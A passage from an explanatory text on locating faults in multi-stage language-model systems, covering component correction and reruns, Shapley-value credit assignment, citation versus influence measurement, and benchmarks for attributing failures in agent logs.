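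Tags on each response let the operator compare periods. With invented numbers, the comparison might look like this:

| Days | Index | Filter | Prompt | Poor answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Old | Old | Old | 4% |
| 4–7 | New | Old | Old | 4% |
| 8–10 | New | New | Old | 9% |
| 11–14 | New | New | New | 9% |

The filter is the most likely cause, but the table doesn't prove it. Users may have asked harder questions from day 8, or the new filter may cause errors only with passages from the new index. If the operator had made all three changes on the same day, the tags would separate only old answers from new ones. The operator would then have to save some questions and rerun them, undoing one change at a time.

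To detect the decline, Cesarano and Monperrus propose software that monitors the answers for shifts, such as more refusals or a change in length, and compares the dates of those shifts with the log of changes. They write that mainstream serving software offers neither this monitoring nor the tags.

### Correcting one output and rerunning the rest

An operator can test whether repairing a component would help by replacing its output with a correct one and running the later stages again. In *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (2016), Nushi, Kamar and colleagues did this with a system that captions photos. A detector lists the objects and activities in the photo. A language model, which has no access to the photo, turns the list into 500 likely captions, and a ranking component picks the best one.

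Paid online workers judged the system's captions for 1,000 photos. Workers then corrected one component's output, the later components ran on the corrected version, and workers judged the new captions.

| What the workers corrected | Satisfactory captions |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 57.8% |
| Detector, objects only | 69.1% |
| Detector, activities only | 57.1% |
| Detector, objects and activities | 68.0% |
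| Language model | 59.3% |
| Ranking | 73.6% |
| All three components | 86.9% |

Correcting the ranking helped most, although the system's designers had expected the detector to matter more. Even perfect ranking would not fix every caption, because for 19.2% of photos most workers found no suitable caption among the top ten.

Correcting the activities seems to have made the captions slightly worse, though the drop is only seven photos in 1,000 and could be chance. Individual photos show how a correction can make a caption worse. In one case, the detector had wrongly listed a computer in a photo of a teddy bear wearing glasses. After workers removed the word, the language model produced a caption about a person, because a teddy bear wearing glasses was too improbable. A repair can also make results worse when a later component compensates for an earlier one's usual mistakes. If the operator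 of the example service had told the judge to mark down long answers because B's used to be needlessly long, an improved B could lose to a worse model whenever a good answer had to be long.

The gains from correcting the detector, language model and ranking separately add up to 27.5 percentage points, and correcting all three together gained 29.1 points. The corrections therefore barely interacted on average, although opposite effects in different photos may have cancelled out.

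The method works only on outputs that people can read and correct. Nobody can correct an embedding by hand, so the operator of the example service would treat the embedding model and the index as one stage and correct the passages they return. Human corrections are better than most real repairs, so the gains are closer to an upper limit than to a forecast. All the corrections and judgments together cost $1,850.

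Language models can answer the same input differently from run to run. If A answers "16 weeks" after the operator swaps in the new policy, it might have given that answer without the swap. The operator should run A several times with each passage. If A is right in 6 of 20 runs with the newsletter and 19 of 20 with the policy, the passage clearly affects the answer.

### When neither repair helps alone

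Nushi and colleagues point out that repairing one of two faulty components may not correct the result until someone repairs the other too. Suppose the search wrongly returns the travel policy, and A, the only model the router chose, always confuses old figures with new ones. If the operator repairs only the search, A gets the right passage but still answers "10 weeks". If the operator repairs only A, it reads the travel policy correctly, but that policy doesn't cover parental leave.

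This differs from the newsletter example, where repairing either the search or A was enough. In the table, 1 stands for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

| Repaired | Travel policy: both repairs needed | Newsletter: either repair enough |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Search only | 0 | 1 |
| Model A only | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

Shapley values, from game theory, are a standard way to divide the credit for a joint result. The operator imagines making the repairs one after another, credits each repair with the improvement at the moment it is made, and averages over every possible order. If v is the value in the table, the search gets

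φ(search) = ½[v(search) − v(neither)] + ½[v(both) − v(A)]

In the travel policy case this is ½(0 − 0) + ½(1 − 0) = ½. In the newsletter case it is ½(1 − 0) + ½(1 − 1) = ½. The same calculation also gives Model A ½ in each case.

The Shapley values are therefore identical in two cases that need different repairs. The operator has to make both repairs in the travel policy case but can choose the cheaper one in the newsletter case. The operator can see this difference in the table of combinations but not in the Shapley values. Shapley values are more useful for dividing an average improvement over many requests, but calculating them requires a result for every combination. With six stages, that means 64 combinations, each run several times. Nushi and colleagues report results for each component and for all three together but not for pairs, so nobody can calculate Shapley values from their published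 figures.

### Sources an answer cites and sources that affect it

An operator can also remove a retrieved passage and see whether the answer changes. A citation doesn't settle this, because a model can cite a passage that made no difference and leave out one that did. Faizan and Alharthi built ProvenAI to measure the two separately. For each retrieved passage, it runs the question again without that passage and calculates

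influence = 0.8 × change in the answer's words + 0.2 × change in its citations

where both changes run from 0 to 1.

One ProvenAI example asks whether the film directors Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. The model received ten passages, answered correctly and cited the two right ones. According to ProvenAI, one of the cited passages had little influence on the answer, while seven of the eight uncited passages had a lot of influence.

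This is weak evidence that the passages an answer cites differ from those that influence it. ProvenAI normally sets its threshold at the median score for each question, so at least half of the passages count as influential by design. The average influence in the example was 0.97. If that is the average of all ten scores, none can be below about 0.65, so even the passages with "little influence" changed most of the answer's wording or citations. The measure also doesn't distinguish a reworded answer from one with a different conclusion, and the example comes from a small model with 3 billion parameters.

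Faizan and Alharthi switched off the removal test in their main experiment of 7,405 questions because it needs about eleven model runs per question. In that experiment, the answers were right 53.5% of the time, while the citations scored 71.6% for matching the expected sources, so an answer with good citations can still be wrong.

The operator of the example service would do better to ignore the wording and check whether the answer changes from "10 weeks" to "16 weeks". Removing passages one at a time can also miss a passage that matters. If two passages both contain "10 weeks", removing only one leaves the answer unchanged because the other still supplies the figure. The operator would have to test them together, as with the repairs.

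### Finding the faulty step from the log

Reruns are expensive, so researchers have tested whether a language model can find the faulty step by reading the log. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, introduced the Who&When benchmark, with 184 failed runs from 127 systems. They write Z = 1 if a run fails and Z = 0 if it succeeds. If τ is the original run and τ⁽ᵗ⁾ is the same run with step t corrected, the faulty step is the earliest t for which

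Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ⁽ᵗ⁾) = 0

The definition assumes that once step t is corrected, every later step also goes right. In the travel policy case, the faulty step is therefore the search, even though a real rerun with only the search corrected would still fail.

*Artifact-to-Capability* (2026) points out that people assigned the labels by reading the logs, not by doing reruns. Three experts spent about 84 hours labeling, and each was unsure of 15% to 30% of their labels.

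GPT-4o named the right agent 53.5% of the time when it read the whole log at once. It found the right step 14.2% of the time when it read one step at a time. On the shorter runs, it found the right step less often than random guessing would (19.1%, according to Zhang and colleagues) unless it was given the correct final answer.

Newer models do much better on these shorter runs. In *CatchBench*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) gave eleven models the logs from 126 of these runs, and the models read each log all at once. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) tested six recent models on longer tasks.

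| Study | Judge | Failed runs | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | GPT-4o, whole log | 126 short runs | About 13% |
| Zhao and colleagues | GPT-5.5, whole log | The same 126 | 45.2% |
| Zhao and colleagues, outside the main comparison | GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, whole log | The same 126 | 45.2% to 50.0% |
| Zhang and colleagues | GPT-4o, two methods combined | 58 mostly longer runs | 12.3% |
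| Chen and colleagues | Software agent that searches the trace | 220 runs with full inputs | 30.3% |
| Chen and colleagues | The same, with reruns | The same 220 | 33.3% |
| *Locating Hidden Failures* | DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen 3.5 | Software engineering | 17.9% and 19.1% |

In Zhao and colleagues' test, random guessing scored 11.9% on the 126 short runs, so GPT-5.5 is far above chance but still misses more than half of the faulty steps. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a specialised method that found the faulty step more often than competing methods on both parts of Who&When, but it too was much better at identifying the agent than the step.

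Recognising that a run failed is easier. In *Locating Hidden Failures*, the best models scored between 69.9% and 88.2%, depending on the type of task, on a measure that penalises both missed failures and false alarms.

Early mistakes are especially hard to find. *TrajAudit* (2026), which diagnoses programming agents, found 19% to 26% of the errors that occurred in the first fifth of a run and 54% to 57% of those near the middle. A flawed plan may have no visible effect until many steps later, and the tool often picks the step where the effect appears.

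Some of the answers marked wrong are also reasonable. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) found that some runs had several plausible points of failure, and that a model often picked a later step than the labelled one in the same chain of errors. People also disagree more on long runs. In *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), agreement between three annotators was 0.91 for runs averaging 29 steps and 0.67 for runs averaging 120, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

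Benchmarks also define the faulty step differently. According to *CoLFA* (2026), the LongRCA benchmark ignores errors that a later step corrects. If a later component was supposed to catch a mistake but missed it, Chen and colleagues label that component's step as the faulty one. In the newsletter example, they would label the judge's choice as the faulty step, whereas under Who&When's definition it would be the search.

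Researchers can avoid some of this ambiguity by creating the failures themselves. *ReCast* (2026) describes the Who&When Pro dataset, whose developers inserted errors into successful runs and kept the 12,326 cases in which the run then failed. The developers know where each error is, but inserting it can leave other clues to its location. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found such clues in Who&When Pro. Models trained on its labels beat GPT-4.1 by 41 percentage points, partly by noticing where one agent's reasoning stopped. Adding more reasoning after that point reduced accuracy by up to 99 points.

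An operator can use a model's reading of the log to choose which steps to test, then correct those steps and rerun. *Dittany* (2026) mentions an existing tool, DoVer, that works this way. Reruns raised accuracy by only three points in Chen and colleagues' experiment, but they also show whether a repair would have worked, which reading the log cannot establish.

Log reading may be more useful over many failures than for a single one. Across the 58 mostly longer runs in Who&When, all three of Zhang and colleagues' methods correctly identified the agent responsible for the most failures, even though they got most of the individual steps wrong. An operator could use counts of failures per agent to decide which component to improve first. The counts would mislead if the model reading the logs systematically attributed one component's errors to another, for instance to the judge when they began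 in the search.
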